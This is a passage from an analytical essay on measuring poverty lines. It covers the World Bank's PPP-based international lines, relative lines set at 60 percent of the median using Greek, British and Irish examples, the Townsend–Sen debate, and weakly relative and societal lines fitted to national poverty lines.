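The problem starts with the PPPs, because the ICP compares prices for average households and whole economies, and the poor buy different things. Suppose two countries both have a PPP of 10 shillings to the dollar, so that the line is 30 shillings a day in each. Rice costs 10 shillings a kilo in the first country and 15 in the second, where cheaper rents and haircuts bring the average down to the same level. The Bank would treat a person on the line in either country as equally poor, even though someone who spent everything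 on rice would get three kilos a day in the first and only two in the second.

Moatsos tested the method on Europe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has calculated poverty lines for EU countries with one consistent procedure, so that each line buys a comparable standard of living. Moatsos replaced them with a single line for all the countries, $21.82 a day in 2021 PPP dollars. The number of poor people fell by 82 percent in Finland and by 53 percent in Belgium, and rose by 56 percent in Romania. On average, a country's poverty rate changed by almost 7 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 15 percent. The test is convincing about the principle because the original lines are comparable. It doesn't show how large the errors are in low-income countries, which have no such set of lines to check against.

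The national lines behind the $3.00 figure are less comparable than the European ones because statistical offices choose different calorie targets, reference groups and ways to adjust for regional prices. Moatsos calculates that the lines' standard deviation is more than half their mean. That spread is due partly to real differences in what governments regard as poverty and partly to differences in method.

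His best-known example is India. The Bank has published three poverty rates for 2011: 22.8 percent with the 2011 PPPs, 16.2 percent with the 2017 PPPs and 27.1 percent with the 2021 PPPs. As Moatsos says, nothing that happened to poor Indians in 2011 can explain the differences. He attributes all of them to the PPPs and their associated lines, but this is wrong for the first change. India's Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reports that at the same $2.15 line the rate was 22.9 percent with the old way of asking about consumption and 16.2 percent with the new one. Moving the line from $1.90 to $2.15 therefore left India's rate almost unchanged, and the fall of nearly 7 points came from the change in survey method. The later rise to 27.1 percent does support his criticism, because the survey method stayed the same while the line and PPPs changed.

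The World Bank defends its revisions by saying that its method hasn't changed. It still takes the typical line of the poorest countries, and it insists that the new lines "do not reflect rising ambitions" but better measurement of what basic needs cost. It also says that it shouldn't tell governments how to define poverty. According to Moatsos, the Bank used this argument in 2016 to turn down a supplementary count based on the cost of basic needs.

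The claim about method is true of the 2025 revision compared with the one before, but too strong for the whole period since 1990. The Bank first set the line by inspection, then used a median, then a mean, and then a median again, with a different group of countries nearly every time. Throughout, it has kept the general idea that the line should reflect the standards of the poorest countries.

The claim about better measurement is harder to judge. If the old surveys missed spending that poor families had to make, the old lines were too low and the Bank was right to raise them. But the non-food allowance depends on what households spend, which isn't always what they need, so a better questionnaire can raise the allowance without revealing any need that officials had overlooked. The Bank has good grounds for saying that governments had to adjust their lines to fit the new surveys, but that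 doesn't establish that the higher line describes the old minimum more accurately.

Moatsos concludes that no country should base its poverty policy on the international line, and the Bank also recommends using a country's own line to judge its poverty and decide whom to help. They disagree about the world total. Moatsos thinks the margin of error is too wide for the figures to show reliably whether poverty is falling from one year to the next. The Atkinson Commission had recommended estimating that margin with all sources of error included. The Bank recognised that this was important but decided not to do it in the foreseeable future, so its headline counts still don't include such an estimate.

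### What stays fixed, and what the trend shows

Between revisions, the international line is a fixed line, with an income elasticity of 0. When the Bank revises the line, it applies the same rule, which sets the line at whatever the typical low-income country treats as poverty. The new amount can differ because prices change, governments raise their standards, surveys improve, or countries join or leave the low-income group.

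This doesn't make it a relative line in disguise. In the 2025 update, the line rose by 26 percent more than American inflation, while the Bank's estimate of the world's median consumption or income in 2024 barely changed in real terms. The group of countries that sets the line is also shrinking. Tetteh-Baah notes that 58 percent of the world's population lived in low-income countries in 1990 and only 9 percent in 2019. As countries get richer they leave the group, and those that stay behind determine what counts as extreme poverty for everyone. General prosperity therefore affects the line much less than it would affect 60 percent of a median. (The Bank also publishes a "societal" line that does rise with each country's median.)

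When the Bank adopts a new line, it recalculates every year back to 1990, which avoids the kind of break that now runs through the British series. It also keeps the estimates with the 2017 PPPs available for comparison. Each vintage gives its own trend:

| Line | Start | End | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 (2011 PPPs) | 36.1% in 1991 | 9.3% in 2017 | 74% |
| $2.15 (2017 PPPs) | 37.5% in 1991 | 9.1% in 2017 | 76% |
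| $3.00 (2021 PPPs) | 43% in 1990 | 10.5% in 2022 | 76% |

The periods differ slightly, but the rate fell by about three quarters in all three sets of estimates. The choice of line has more effect on the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty. The $3.00 line raised the 1990 rate by 6 percentage points but the 2022 rate by only 1.5, mainly because of revised figures for East Asia, especially China. As a result, the Bank now estimates that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022, up from its previous estimate of 1.3 billion.

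Agreement between the vintages is only partly reassuring, because they share most of their surveys and price indices. If a country's price index has understated inflation since 1990, all three lines will be too low there today. All three are also very low. The Bank has another line, now $8.30, typical of upper-middle-income countries. About 3.7 billion people lived below it in 1990 and about 3.8 billion in 2022. The share below it still fell because the world's population grew, but it fell far less than the share below $3.00.

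The version of the line matters most for targets. The Bank wants to reduce extreme poverty to 3 percent of the world's population by 2030, and it kept that target when it raised the line. In 2024 the rate was about 10 percent at $3.00 and would have been between 6 and 7 percent at $2.38. The Bank would miss the target with either line if recent trends continue, but more than a third of the gap between the 2024 rate and the target came from raising the line.

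## Lines set as a share of median income

The main poverty line in both the European Union and Britain is 60 percent of the current national median income. Statisticians adjust each household's income for its size, find that year's median, m(t), and take 60 percent of it:

z(t) = 0.6 × m(t)

The next year they start again with new incomes. The formula has no reference year and no price index, so the line goes down as well as up. (A designer could add a floor to stop it from falling, but the EU and British rules don't have one.)

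Cyprus Mail's *Greece records rise in social exclusion as material deprivation grows* (2026) gives the Greek line in the 2025 survey as €7,020 a year for someone living alone. For a couple with two children under 14, Eurostat's weights add up to 2.1, so the line was €14,742. In Britain, where DWP puts the 2024/25 median before housing costs at £719 a week, the line for a couple without children is £431.

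According to Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate in the EU remains broadly stable*, 72.4 million people, or 16.3 percent of the EU population, had incomes below the line in 2024, based on the 2025 survey. Eurostat estimates a rate of 16.4 percent for 2025 incomes, but the increase is not statistically significant. Both rates are close to the latest British rate of 16 percent, measured before housing costs.

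Eurostat uses a separate line for each EU country, based on that country's median income, and adds up the results to get the EU figure. It warns that a low relative income doesn't necessarily mean a low standard of living, which matters a great deal when comparing countries. If everyone in one country had twice the income of their counterparts in another, both countries would have the same poverty rate. Eurostat advises readers to look at the purchasing power of each country's line as well as the number of people below it.

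The 60 percent threshold is a convention. Eurostat also publishes rates for 40, 50 and 70 percent of the median. It cautions that a low percentage can put the line very close to the bottom of the income distribution, where the data are less reliable.

### Five households

Take five households of the same size with incomes of 10, 16, 20, 30 and 50. The median is 20, so the relative line is 12 and only the household on 10 is poor. The table shows three ways real incomes could change, and compares the relative line with a line fixed at 12.

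| Incomes | Relative line | Poor households | Poor households with the line fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 10, 16, 20, 30, 50 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| All halve: 5, 8, 10, 15, 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the second and third fall: 10, 13, 15, 30, 50 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| All rise, but unequally: 13, 20, 35, 50, 80 | 21 | 2 | 0 |

As in the village, halving all incomes leaves relative poverty unchanged but raises the number of households below the fixed line, here from one to three.

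When only the second and third households lose income, relative poverty disappears. The poorest household still has 10, but it no longer counts as poor because the median household now has less.

In the last row everyone is better off, but the two poorest households gain 30 and 25 percent while the median rises by 75 percent. The number of households in relative poverty therefore doubles, even though nobody is below the fixed line any more.

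The result for halving holds for any proportional change. Suppose every income y is multiplied by a positive number k. Households stay in the same order, so the median becomes k × m, and a household is now poor if k × y is less than 0.6 × k × m. Dividing both sides by k gives the original condition, y less than 0.6 × m, so the same households are poor. The poverty gap also stays the same, because it measures each shortfall as a fraction of the line, so k cancels there too. Inflation that is equal for everyone therefore has no effect on relative poverty.

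The rate therefore depends only on each household's income as a share of the median. Adding 10 to every income in the first row would raise the poorest household's share from 50 to 67 percent, so nobody would be poor.

An unchanged rate doesn't prove that all incomes changed in proportion, because some people may have dropped below the line while others rose above it.

### Two slumps and a boom

Something close to each of the three changes has happened in real economies. The next table uses Greek figures from *Decomposing Poverty in Hard Times* (Andriopoulou, Kanavitsa and Tsakloglou, 2020), British ones from the 2014 edition of IFS's annual report, and Irish ones from *Explaining Poverty Trends in Ireland During the Boom* (Layte, Nolan and Whelan, 2015). The last column shows how many people could not afford certain basic goods and services.

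| | Relative line | Anchored line | Deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2007 to 2016 | 19.8% in 2007, 22.0% in 2013, 19.8% in 2016 | 19.8% in 2007, 48% in 2013 | Up by almost 80% |
| Britain before housing costs, 2007/08 to 2012/13 | 18.2% to 15.4% | 16.5% to 16.7% (three-year averages) | Rising among children |
| Britain after housing costs, same years | 22.5% to 21.0% | 20.7% to 22.3% (three-year averages) | (as above) |
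| Ireland, 1994 to 2001 | 16% to 22% | 16% to 2% | Deprived and below the relative line: 8.3% to 4.1% |

The Greek crisis was the longest and deepest in any OECD country since the Second World War. Average disposable income, adjusted for prices and household size, fell by 42 percent between 2009 and 2014. It fell more than GDP did, largely because the government relied so much on tax increases to reduce its deficit. Yet anyone who looked only at the relative rate for 2016 would have thought that poverty was the same as before the crisis. With the 2007 line, adjusted only for inflation, almost half of all Greeks were poor in 2013. (Andriopoulou and colleagues describe this rate as 243 percent higher than in 2007, but 48 percent is 2.43 times 19.8 percent, so it was 143 percent higher.)

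Even with the relative line, the poverty gap showed some of the damage. It was 24 percent larger in 2016 than in 2007, so people below the line were, on average, further below it.

The people counted as poor also changed. Among Greeks aged 65 or over, the relative poverty rate fell from 22.5 to 12.0 percent. Their average real income was still nearly 30 percent lower in 2016 than in 2007, but most other people had lost even more. The share of the population in households headed by an unemployed person rose from 3 percent to 13 percent in 2013, and about half of the people in those households were poor.

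Greek incomes have since risen. The line for a single person was €4,500 in the 2016 survey, according to Protothema's *Almost 4 million Greeks were at risk of poverty last year* (2017), and had risen 56 percent in cash terms by 2025. But the relative rate in the 2025 survey was 19.6 percent, almost the same as in 2007 and 2016. A broader EU indicator rose much more in response to the crisis because it also includes people who are severely deprived or whose households have very little paid work. ELSTAT, the Greek statistics office, reports that it rose from 27.6 percent in 2009 to 36.0 percent in 2014, then fell to 28.9 percent by 2020.

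### Britain's falling line

In Britain, real income before housing costs fell by 4.5 percent at the median between 2007/08 and 2012/13, but rose by 0.9 percent at the 10th percentile. Wages did not keep up with prices, while benefits mostly did. The poorest 30 percent of pensioners got 88 percent of their income from benefits, so the fall in real wages hardly affected them, but it lowered the median and therefore the poverty line.

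After housing costs, the poor also lost income, but relative poverty fell because the middle lost more. Median income fell by 8.7 percent and income at the 10th percentile by 6.4 percent. Lower interest rates had sharply reduced mortgage payments, which mainly helped people with higher incomes, while renters spent a growing share of their income on housing. IFS also reports that the share of children in material deprivation rose by 2.1 percentage points in 2012/13 alone. But the share of people behind on household bills fell from 9.9 percent in 2009/10 to 8.1 percent in 2012/13, perhaps because people fall into arrears when they suddenly lose income rather than when their income is low.

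Between 2009/10 and 2010/11 the real value of the line fell from £259 to £251 a week, as 4NI's *2% fall in child poverty figures* reports, and the number of children in relative poverty fell from 2.6 to 2.3 million. Absolute child poverty didn't change. In the political dispute that followed, ministers argued in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Measuring Child Poverty* (2012) that the 300,000 children "were in fact no better off than before" and that the country needed a different measure, with dimensions such as worklessness, debt and family stability. The problem was reversed in 2011/12, when relative child poverty stayed the same while 300,000 more children fell into absolute poverty, as BBC News' *One in six children lives in poverty, UK statistics show* reports.

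The ministers were right about the 300,000 children, but the law already dealt with the problem. *How do experts think child poverty should be measured in the UK?* (Stewart and Roberts, 2016) points out that the Child Poverty Act 2010 set separate targets for relative poverty, absolute poverty, low income combined with material deprivation, and persistent poverty. Under a rule officials adopted in 2003, child poverty counted as falling only if the first three measures were all improving. The consultation document mentioned the fall in relative poverty five times without explaining that the 2010/11 figures would have failed this test.

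Stewart and Roberts used a freedom of information request to read 251 of the 257 consultation responses, and found strong support for the existing measures. The government nevertheless proposed in 2015 to abolish the measures and their targets. DWP must still by law publish relative, absolute and combined rates, and the current child poverty strategy again uses the relative rate, after housing costs, as one of its two headline measures. The other is "deep material poverty", which means lacking at least 4 of 13 essential items. It affected 13 percent of children in 2024/25.

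### Ireland's boom

Between 1994 and 2001, median income in Ireland rose by 97 percent and prices by 22 percent, so real median income grew by about 61 percent (1.97 divided by 1.22 is about 1.61). Layte and colleagues report 75 percent because they subtract the price increase from the income increase. The relative line for a single adult almost doubled, from €83 to €164 a week.

Benefits also rose faster than prices, but not as fast as the median. The main unemployment benefit went up by just over 20 percent in real terms. Someone who received €83 a week in benefits in 1994 would, at the same real rate of increase, have received about €122 in 2001. That was well above the 1994 line, which had risen with prices to €102, but well below the new one. Old-age pensions rose faster than the unemployment benefit, but the share of pensioners below the relative line still went from about one in twenty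 in 1994 to one in two in 2001.

Kenworthy (2008), in *Has Ireland's Rising Tide Benefited Its Poor?*, argues from the Irish figures against using a relative measure as the main indicator of poverty, because it depends too much on the distribution of income and too little on its level. Layte and colleagues would keep it, but as the third of three tests. They would first check whether people on low incomes have more real income and less deprivation, judged against a fixed list of items. They would then look at low income combined with deprivation, using a list that changes as people's idea of a necessity changes, and only after that check whether fewer people are below the relative line. Irish measures still sometimes move in opposite directions. In the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on Income and Living Conditions (SILC) 2025*, the relative rate rises from 11.7 to 12.6 percent, while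 the share of people who are both below the line and deprived falls from 5.0 to 4.7 percent.

### Townsend and Sen

Relative lines became popular because fixed lines had made poverty in rich countries seem almost over. Surveys in the English city of York that used the same standard each time found that working-class poverty had fallen from 31 percent in 1936 to less than 3 percent in 1951. Peter Townsend, then a young research assistant and later the best-known advocate of the relative view, rejected that conclusion. According to a British Academy memoir, he debated the York researchers and most people thought he had won. He later calculated that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960, using a line 40 percent above the basic welfare rate, plus rent.

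Townsend thought that people are poor when they can't afford to take part in the ordinary life of their society. The resources needed to take part change as new products appear and people come to expect more of one another. A poverty line adjusted only for prices misses these changes. In 1997, the Irish government similarly defined poverty as lacking the resources for a standard of living that Irish society generally regards as acceptable.

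This is an argument for raising the standard as society changes, but it doesn't lead directly to 60 percent of the median. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) quotes Townsend's suggestion that, "lacking an alternative criterion", the standard should follow "the average rise (or fall) in real incomes". Sen, an economist and philosopher, calls this a practical compromise and notes that Townsend's own idea of deprivation was much richer. An income line is a rough substitute for finding out what people can take part in.

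Sen agreed that the relative view had kept people from declaring victory over poverty too early. But he thought it involved confusing absolute needs with fixed ones. The goods a person must have can change over time even if the need itself doesn't depend on comparison with others.

Sen also distinguishes having less than other people from being unable to do something because one has less. For example, to enjoy an uncrowded beach, you have to know about it when others don't, but what you want is a quiet beach, not to be better informed than your neighbours. He applies the same reasoning to Adam Smith's remark that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. People needed the shoes because others wore them, but the need to go out without shame was absolute, since a person either could do it or couldn't.

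For Sen, poverty is therefore absolute in terms of what people are able to do, which he calls their capabilities, but often relative in terms of the goods and income they need to do it. Both he and Townsend would raise an income line as a society gets richer and taking part in it costs more. But Sen would first want to know what people below the line can't do. It would be absurd to call someone poor because they can buy only one Cadillac a day while their neighbours buy two, even though they are worse off than their neighbours.

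Absolute and relative poverty lines differ most when everyone gets poorer. Sen warned that a severe recession could leave many more people in misery without much change in a purely relative measure. He gave the example of the Dutch famine of 1944–45, when hunger was so widespread that comparing people with one another would have revealed little of it. He answered the objection that rich countries no longer suffer such declines by saying that a definition of poverty should work in bad times too, and that relative measures dated from "the balmy sixties, when the only possible direction seemed forward". Greece, a rich country, later suffered such a decline.

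Townsend answered in 1985 with *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*, and Sen replied in the same journal that year. They argued largely over Sen's claim that the idea of poverty has an "absolutist core", and didn't reach agreement. Townsend had already written that a rigorous account of how society determines needs "dissolves the idea of 'absolute' need", which rules out such a core. Sen's example of starvation is hard to reconcile with that position. Society may influence what people eat and how much energy their work takes, but a hungry person needs food even if everyone else is hungry too.

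### What a falling median can prove

The Greek and British figures are strong evidence against judging the living conditions of the poor by the relative rate alone. They also count against the words "or fall" in Townsend's rule of thumb, at least over a few years. Average income in Greece fell by 42 percent in five years, but the rise in deprivation suggests that the cost of a decent life there fell by much less.

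The relative rate correctly showed that people on benefits in Britain had moved closer to the median income. The mistake was to treat this as an improvement in their lives, or to expect one number to measure both their relative position and their living standards.

These cases do not show that a fixed line would be better in the long run either. By 2001, after seven years of rapid growth, Ireland's 1994 line, updated for inflation, was worth only 37 percent of the median, and 2 percent of the population was below it. Yet 4.1 percent were below the relative line and also lacked basic items that Irish people regarded as necessities. At least half of these people must have had incomes above the 1994 line, which therefore left out many people it should have counted as poor.

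In all three countries, deprivation mostly moved in the same direction as poverty measured with the anchored line. During a boom this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fixed list of items behaves much like a fixed line. As incomes grow, more people can afford everything on an old list, even if it omits new necessities. Layte and colleagues accept that the Irish list needed updating. The problem is less serious in a slump, when people lose things they could afford a few years earlier and still need.

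IFS would choose the measure according to the length of the period being studied. Its researchers doubt that people's idea of an acceptable minimum changes with each year's median, so they prefer an absolute line for the years after a recession. They think a relative measure is likely to matter over many decades, because no society's idea of the minimum stays completely fixed. This seems right, but it doesn't determine where the line should be after ten or fifteen years, or how far it should fall in a slump as long as the Greek one.

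Sen's distinction suggests that when a whole society gets poorer, some needs may become cheaper to meet, because people expect less of one another's clothes, presents or hospitality, but food and heating don't become cheaper just because incomes fall. Suppose the line of 12 for the five households consisted of 5 for food and shelter and 7 for taking part in social life, and only the 7 halved when incomes did. The line would then fall to 8.5, and two households would be poor, compared with one under the relative line and three under the fixed one.

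## Lines that rise with income, but more slowly

The line in that example falls by 29 percent, from 12 to 8.5, when the median falls by 50 percent. Its income elasticity is therefore about 0.6, between 0 for a fixed line and 1 for a relative line. Economists call such a line weakly relative, and the World Bank's societal line is one example.

### What a strictly relative line takes for granted

The standard argument for weakly relative lines comes from Ravallion and Chen's *Weakly Relative Poverty* (2011). They asked what one would have to believe to set a poverty line at a constant share of typical income, found two possible answers, and rejected both.

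One is that people care about their income only in comparison with other people's, which Ravallion finds hard to believe. It is especially doubtful for the very poor. A study in Malawi by Ravallion and Michael Lokshin suggests that very poor people gain more from having better-off friends and neighbours than they lose by feeling deprived next to them, and that the loss exceeds the gain only at higher incomes.

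The other answer starts from Sen's idea that people need money to take part in social life without shame. Taking part can be expensive even for the poor. Poor villagers in India spend a lot on weddings and festivals, which keep up the social ties they depend on in hard times. In Yemen, people discuss local affairs over qat, a mild stimulant, and anyone who refuses it risks being shut out. Adam Smith mentioned a linen shirt as well as leather shoes, and the shirt presumably cost the poorest labourer as much as anyone else. A line set at a constant share of typical income doesn't allow for this, because it implies that the cost of taking part is also a constant share, and so close to zero in the poorest places.

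In very poor countries, a strictly relative line can fall below what a person needs to survive. Ravallion and Chen (2017), in *Welfare-Consistent Global Poverty Measures*, put average consumption in the Democratic Republic of Congo at $0.76 a day in 2011 prices. A line set at half that average would be $0.38, which they think almost certainly wouldn't keep anyone alive for long.

They therefore want any poverty measure to satisfy what they call the weak relativity axiom. Measured poverty should fall when all incomes rise by the same proportion, and rise when they all fall by the same proportion. A strictly relative line fails this test because the number of people counted as poor doesn't change in either case.

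### A floor, a constant and a share

The lines that Ravallion and Chen proposed have the form

z = the larger of f and (a + s × m)

where m is typical income, f is a floor, a is a constant amount and s is a share between 0 and 1. In a poor country the floor is the larger of the two, and the line is fixed. In a richer one the line rises with typical income. The floor takes over when a + s × m is less than f, which happens when m is below (f − a) ÷ s.

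Above that point, the income elasticity of the line is

elasticity = (s × m) ÷ (a + s × m)

This is less than 1 as long as a is greater than zero, and it gets closer to 1 as m grows and a becomes a smaller part of the total. In very rich countries, a weakly relative line is therefore almost strictly relative.

The line passes the test because of its constant, a. Suppose every income is multiplied by k. Where the floor doesn't apply, a household is then poor if k × y is less than a + s × k × m. Dividing by k gives y less than a ÷ k + s × m. When incomes grow, k is above 1 and a ÷ k is smaller than a, so a household must have had a lower original income to count as poor. When incomes shrink, a ÷ k is larger than a, and households that were just above the line fall below it.

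In 2001, Atkinson, who later led the World Bank's commission, and the economist François Bourguignon had proposed a line without the constant. It was the larger of $1 a day and 37 percent of average consumption. Once a country's average passed $2.70 a day, the line was strictly relative, so if everyone's consumption in a country like China had grown at the same rate, its poverty rate would not have changed. Ravallion and Chen used a floor of $1.25 a day and a share of one third, and added a constant of $0.60 to the share, with dollar amounts in 2005 prices. Their floor applies when average consumption is below $1.95 a day.

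For the five households of the last section, the line could be the larger of 9 and (2 plus half the median). It stays at the floor of 9 when the median is below 14.

| Incomes | 2 plus half the median | Line | Poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 10, 16, 20, 30, 50 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| All halve: 5, 8, 10, 15, 25 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Only the second and third fall: 10, 13, 15, 30, 50 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
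| All rise, but unequally: 13, 20, 35, 50, 80 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 1 |

After all incomes halve, two households are poor under this line, compared with one under the relative line and three under the fixed line. The second household is counted only because of the floor. Without the floor, the line would be 7 and only the household on 5 would be poor, as with the relative line. The poverty gap would still rise, from 3.3 to 5.7 percent, because that household's shortfall would be a larger share of the line.

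The third row shows a weakness that the mixed line shares with the relative one. The median falls to 15, which is still too high for the floor to apply, so the line drops below 10 and the poorest household is no longer counted as poor, even though its income hasn't risen.

### The World Bank's societal line

The Atkinson Commission recommended that the World Bank publish a measure with both fixed and relative elements. Jolliffe and Prydz designed one in *Societal Poverty* (2017). They took 699 national poverty lines from 107 countries outside the OECD, worked out from official poverty rates in the same way as the lines behind the $3.00 figure. They then fitted a straight line to predict a country's poverty line from its median income or consumption.

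The best fit was $0.98 plus 53 percent of the median, in 2011 prices. With only one recent line from each of 104 countries, the best fit was $1.01 plus 50 percent. They rounded this to $1 plus 50 percent of the median. They also tried the mean, but its prediction errors were more than 10 percent larger, perhaps because very high incomes are a poor guide to what basic needs cost.

Ravallion and Chen included a floor because the national lines of the poorest countries in their data hardly rose with income. Jolliffe and Prydz found no such flat range in their larger set of lines, so they preferred a formula without a floor. But they also offered a version with a floor, partly because an amount close to $1 buys so little. By one estimate they cite, $1.02 a day pays for a diet of 1,700 calories and almost nothing else. A floor at the international line also ensures that everyone in extreme poverty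 counts as poor by the societal measure.

The Bank uses the version with the floor and calls it the societal poverty line. In 2017 prices, the line was the larger of $2.15 and $1.15 plus half the median, so the floor applied when the median was below $2.00. In 2021 prices, the floor is $3.00, and the constant is about $1.30 if adjusted for American inflation and rounded to the nearest 10 cents, as the Bank does with the floor. The floor then applies when the median is below about $3.40. Because the floor rose by much more than inflation in 2025, it now applies to countries that the relative part of the formula would have covered before.

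With the 2011 constants, a typical low-income country with a median of $2.10 a day had a societal line of $2.05 without the floor, and an elasticity of about 0.5. A typical high-income country, with a median of $40, had a line of $21 and an elasticity of 0.95. So in a rich country, the formula does little to stop the line from falling with incomes in a slump. If the $40 median fell by 42 percent, as average income did in Greece, the line would fall by 40 percent, from $21 to $12.60, which is still far above the $1.90 floor.

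Under the societal count, people with the same purchasing power can also be classified differently depending on where they live. Someone on $5 a day is poor in a country with a median of $10, where the line is $6, while someone on $4 a day is not poor in a country with a median of $4, where the line is $3. This is intended, since the measure is about what people need in their own society, but it means the worldwide total does not reflect a single material standard.

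Jolliffe and Prydz compared the societal count with the count at $1.90 a day:

| World | 1990 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1.90 a day | 35% | 11% |
| Below the societal line | 43% | 30% |

The fixed-line rate fell by more than two thirds and the societal rate by less than a third. In 2013, 767 million people lived on less than $1.90 a day, while almost 2.2 billion were below the societal line, about as many as in 1990. The average societal line rose from $5.20 to $6.70 over the period. In East Asia and the Pacific the societal rate still fell from 55 to 26 percent, because growth there was faster than the rise in the line. In high-income countries it stayed at about 16 percent.

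### How lines called absolute have risen

Jolliffe and Prydz fitted their formula mainly to differences between countries. Whether it can also guide how a line should change as one country gets richer depends partly on whether governments and experts raise their lines over time. Good evidence suggests that they do, even when they call the lines absolute.

Fisher's history of American poverty lines reports that expert budgets meant to describe a bare minimum rose with income in the decades before there was an official line. Between 1905 and 1960, they rose by about 0.75 percent in real terms for every 1 percent rise in real income per person. Ravallion and Chen cite a 1973 study by Kilpatrick, which used survey answers and found that the income ordinary Americans said people need rose by about 0.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in income.

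The most widely cited American line of the early twentieth century, published by Robert Hunter in 1904, was worth roughly $1 a day on the World Bank's old scale. Ravallion and Chen put the official American line for 2011 at $15.62 per person per day, for a family of four. Because that line rises only with prices, it is now low by international standards. They would expect a country as rich as the United States to have a line of about $27.57, based on the pattern in other countries. Part of the resistance to raising the official line is practical, since some public spending depends on the official poverty rate.

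China has raised its official line for rural areas twice. Chen and Ravallion (2020), in *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China*, converted the three lines into 2011 PPP dollars per day:

| Year of the line | Line | Average rural income | Line as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $0.98 | $1.53 | 64% |
| 2000 | $1.30 | $2.76 | 47% |
| 2011 | $2.29 | $6.30 | 36% |

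Between 1985 and 2011 the line rose by 134 percent, much less than average rural income, which rose by 312 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an elasticity of 0.43, as Chen and Ravallion report. For changes this large, though, the elasticity depends on how it is calculated. A line that rose by 0.6 percent for each successive 1 percent rise in income would also have risen by about 134 percent in total, so this method gives an elasticity of about 0.6. All three lines are very close to $0.55 plus 27.6 percent of average rural income, although no Chinese official used such a formula.

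China's statisticians based every version of the poverty line on 2,100 calories a day. In 1985 those calories came mostly from coarse grains and potatoes. The 2011 line allows for about the same weight of vegetables, but at a price two and a half times as high in real terms, which suggests that the vegetables are better and more varied. Food made up 85 percent of the 1985 line and only 53 percent of the latest one, which also includes some money for schooling, health care and housing.

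These revisions hid much of the fall in rural poverty. The rural poverty rate fell from 24 percent in 1985 to 16 percent in 2011 when measured with each year's own line, but it would have fallen to 4 percent with the 1985 line. Chen and Ravallion found that the poverty gap even rose slightly, from 5.7 to 6.3 percent, using each year's line.

Some of the increase may have corrected a line that was set too low to begin with. At $0.98 a day, the 1985 line would have been the sixth lowest among 146 national lines, and Chen and Ravallion mention that officials may have had political reasons for keeping it low. If part of the increase was a correction, the Chinese elasticity overstates how much the government's idea of poverty changed, although the new allowances and the change in the food basket suggest that it did change.

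The World Bank acknowledges the same drift in its higher lines, which it bases on the national lines of middle-income countries. In 2025 it raised the line for lower-middle-income countries from $3.65 to $4.20 and the line for upper-middle-income countries from $6.85 to $8.30. It says these increases partly reflect rising standards, and that some countries may therefore show more poverty even if their own data haven't changed.

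### Governments' choices and people's needs

Every constant in these formulas comes from lines that governments chose, which may differ from what people need. Jolliffe and Prydz found that among countries with the same median, lines at the 90th percentile are about twice as high as those at the 10th. A formula fitted to all these lines gives the typical choice, even if most governments set theirs too low or too high.

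Ravallion and Chen replied in 2011 that officials who draw up a poverty line make many decisions, such as how varied the diet should be and how much to allow for things other than food. These officials know that the public will reject a line that looks absurdly low or high, so the line should reflect what people in that country understand by poverty. The reply is plausible, but it shows only that the lines reflect local opinion. Richer countries might have higher lines because an acceptable life costs more there, or because people there have come to expect a better life for the poor.

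In their 2017 paper, Ravallion and Chen call this a "deep identification problem", because the lines alone can't show whether people living at them in different countries are equally well off. Suppose country A has a line of $3 and a richer country B has a line of $9. If a person on $9 in B is exactly as well off as a person on $3 in A, allowing for the cost of taking part in each society, a worldwide count that treats people equally should use both lines. But if the person in B is better off and B just sets a higher standard, the count should use the same line in both countries.

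Comparing one country at different times suggests that the differences between countries exaggerate how fast lines rise with income, though it doesn't solve this problem. Ravallion estimates an elasticity to average income of 0.74 across about 600 national lines, but 0.52 when he uses only the changes within each country over time. The estimate may drop because governments are slow to revise their lines, or because some of the difference between rich and poor countries' lines comes from lasting national habits unrelated to income.

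Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on governments. In 2015 researchers asked 2,000 rural households in China for the income below which they would feel poor. The average answer was about three times the official line. Chen and Ravallion's weakly relative line for China, fitted to the lines of other countries, was close to this, at 3.3 times the official line in 2014. This is some evidence that the formula matches what people regard as poverty. It is weaker evidence about need, because people's expectations affect when they feel poor, just as they affect what governments choose.

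### A lower and an upper bound

Since the data can't separate rising costs from rising standards, Ravallion and Chen proposed in 2017 to publish a lower and an upper bound on the number of poor people. The lower bound uses the World Bank's fixed line, then $1.90, and is right if richer countries have higher lines only because they set higher standards. The upper bound uses a weakly relative line fitted to 145 national lines, and is right if richer countries have higher lines only because it costs more there to be equally well off.

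The upper line is $0.90 plus 70 percent of an adjusted average income, or $1.90 if that is larger. Ravallion and Chen adjust the average by multiplying it by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The result equals the average of the lower income in randomly chosen pairs of people. For the five households, the ordinary average is 25.2 and the adjusted one is 17.7. They prefer the adjusted average to the median because the median doesn't depend on how much the rich have, and to the ordinary average because that gives the rich too much weight. The adjusted average also predicts national poverty lines slightly better than the median does.

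They applied both lines to more than 1,500 surveys from 150 countries. Between 1990 and 2013, the share of the world's population below the lower line fell by about 1 percentage point a year, and the share below the upper line by about 0.7 points. The number of people below the lower line fell by 47 million a year and the number below the upper line by 11 million, so the number between the two lines grew by 36 million a year. In developing countries, the number between the lines rose by about four fifths as much as the number below the fixed line fell.

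When both counts move in the same direction, one can usually draw a conclusion without settling the argument about costs and standards. To be certain that poverty fell, one has to allow that the truth may have been near the lower bound in the first year and near the upper bound in the last. If one treats Jolliffe and Prydz's societal rate as an upper bound, the poverty rate fell even on this test, from at least 35 percent of the world's population in 1990 to at most 30 percent in 2013. The test doesn't show that the number of poor people fell, because more people were below the societal line in 2013 than below the fixed line in 1990.

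The bounds also support some comparisons between places. In 2013, sub-Saharan Africa had the highest poverty rate by either line, with 41 percent of people below the lower line and about half below the upper one. In high-income countries, less than 1 percent of people were below the lower line and 19 percent were below the upper one.

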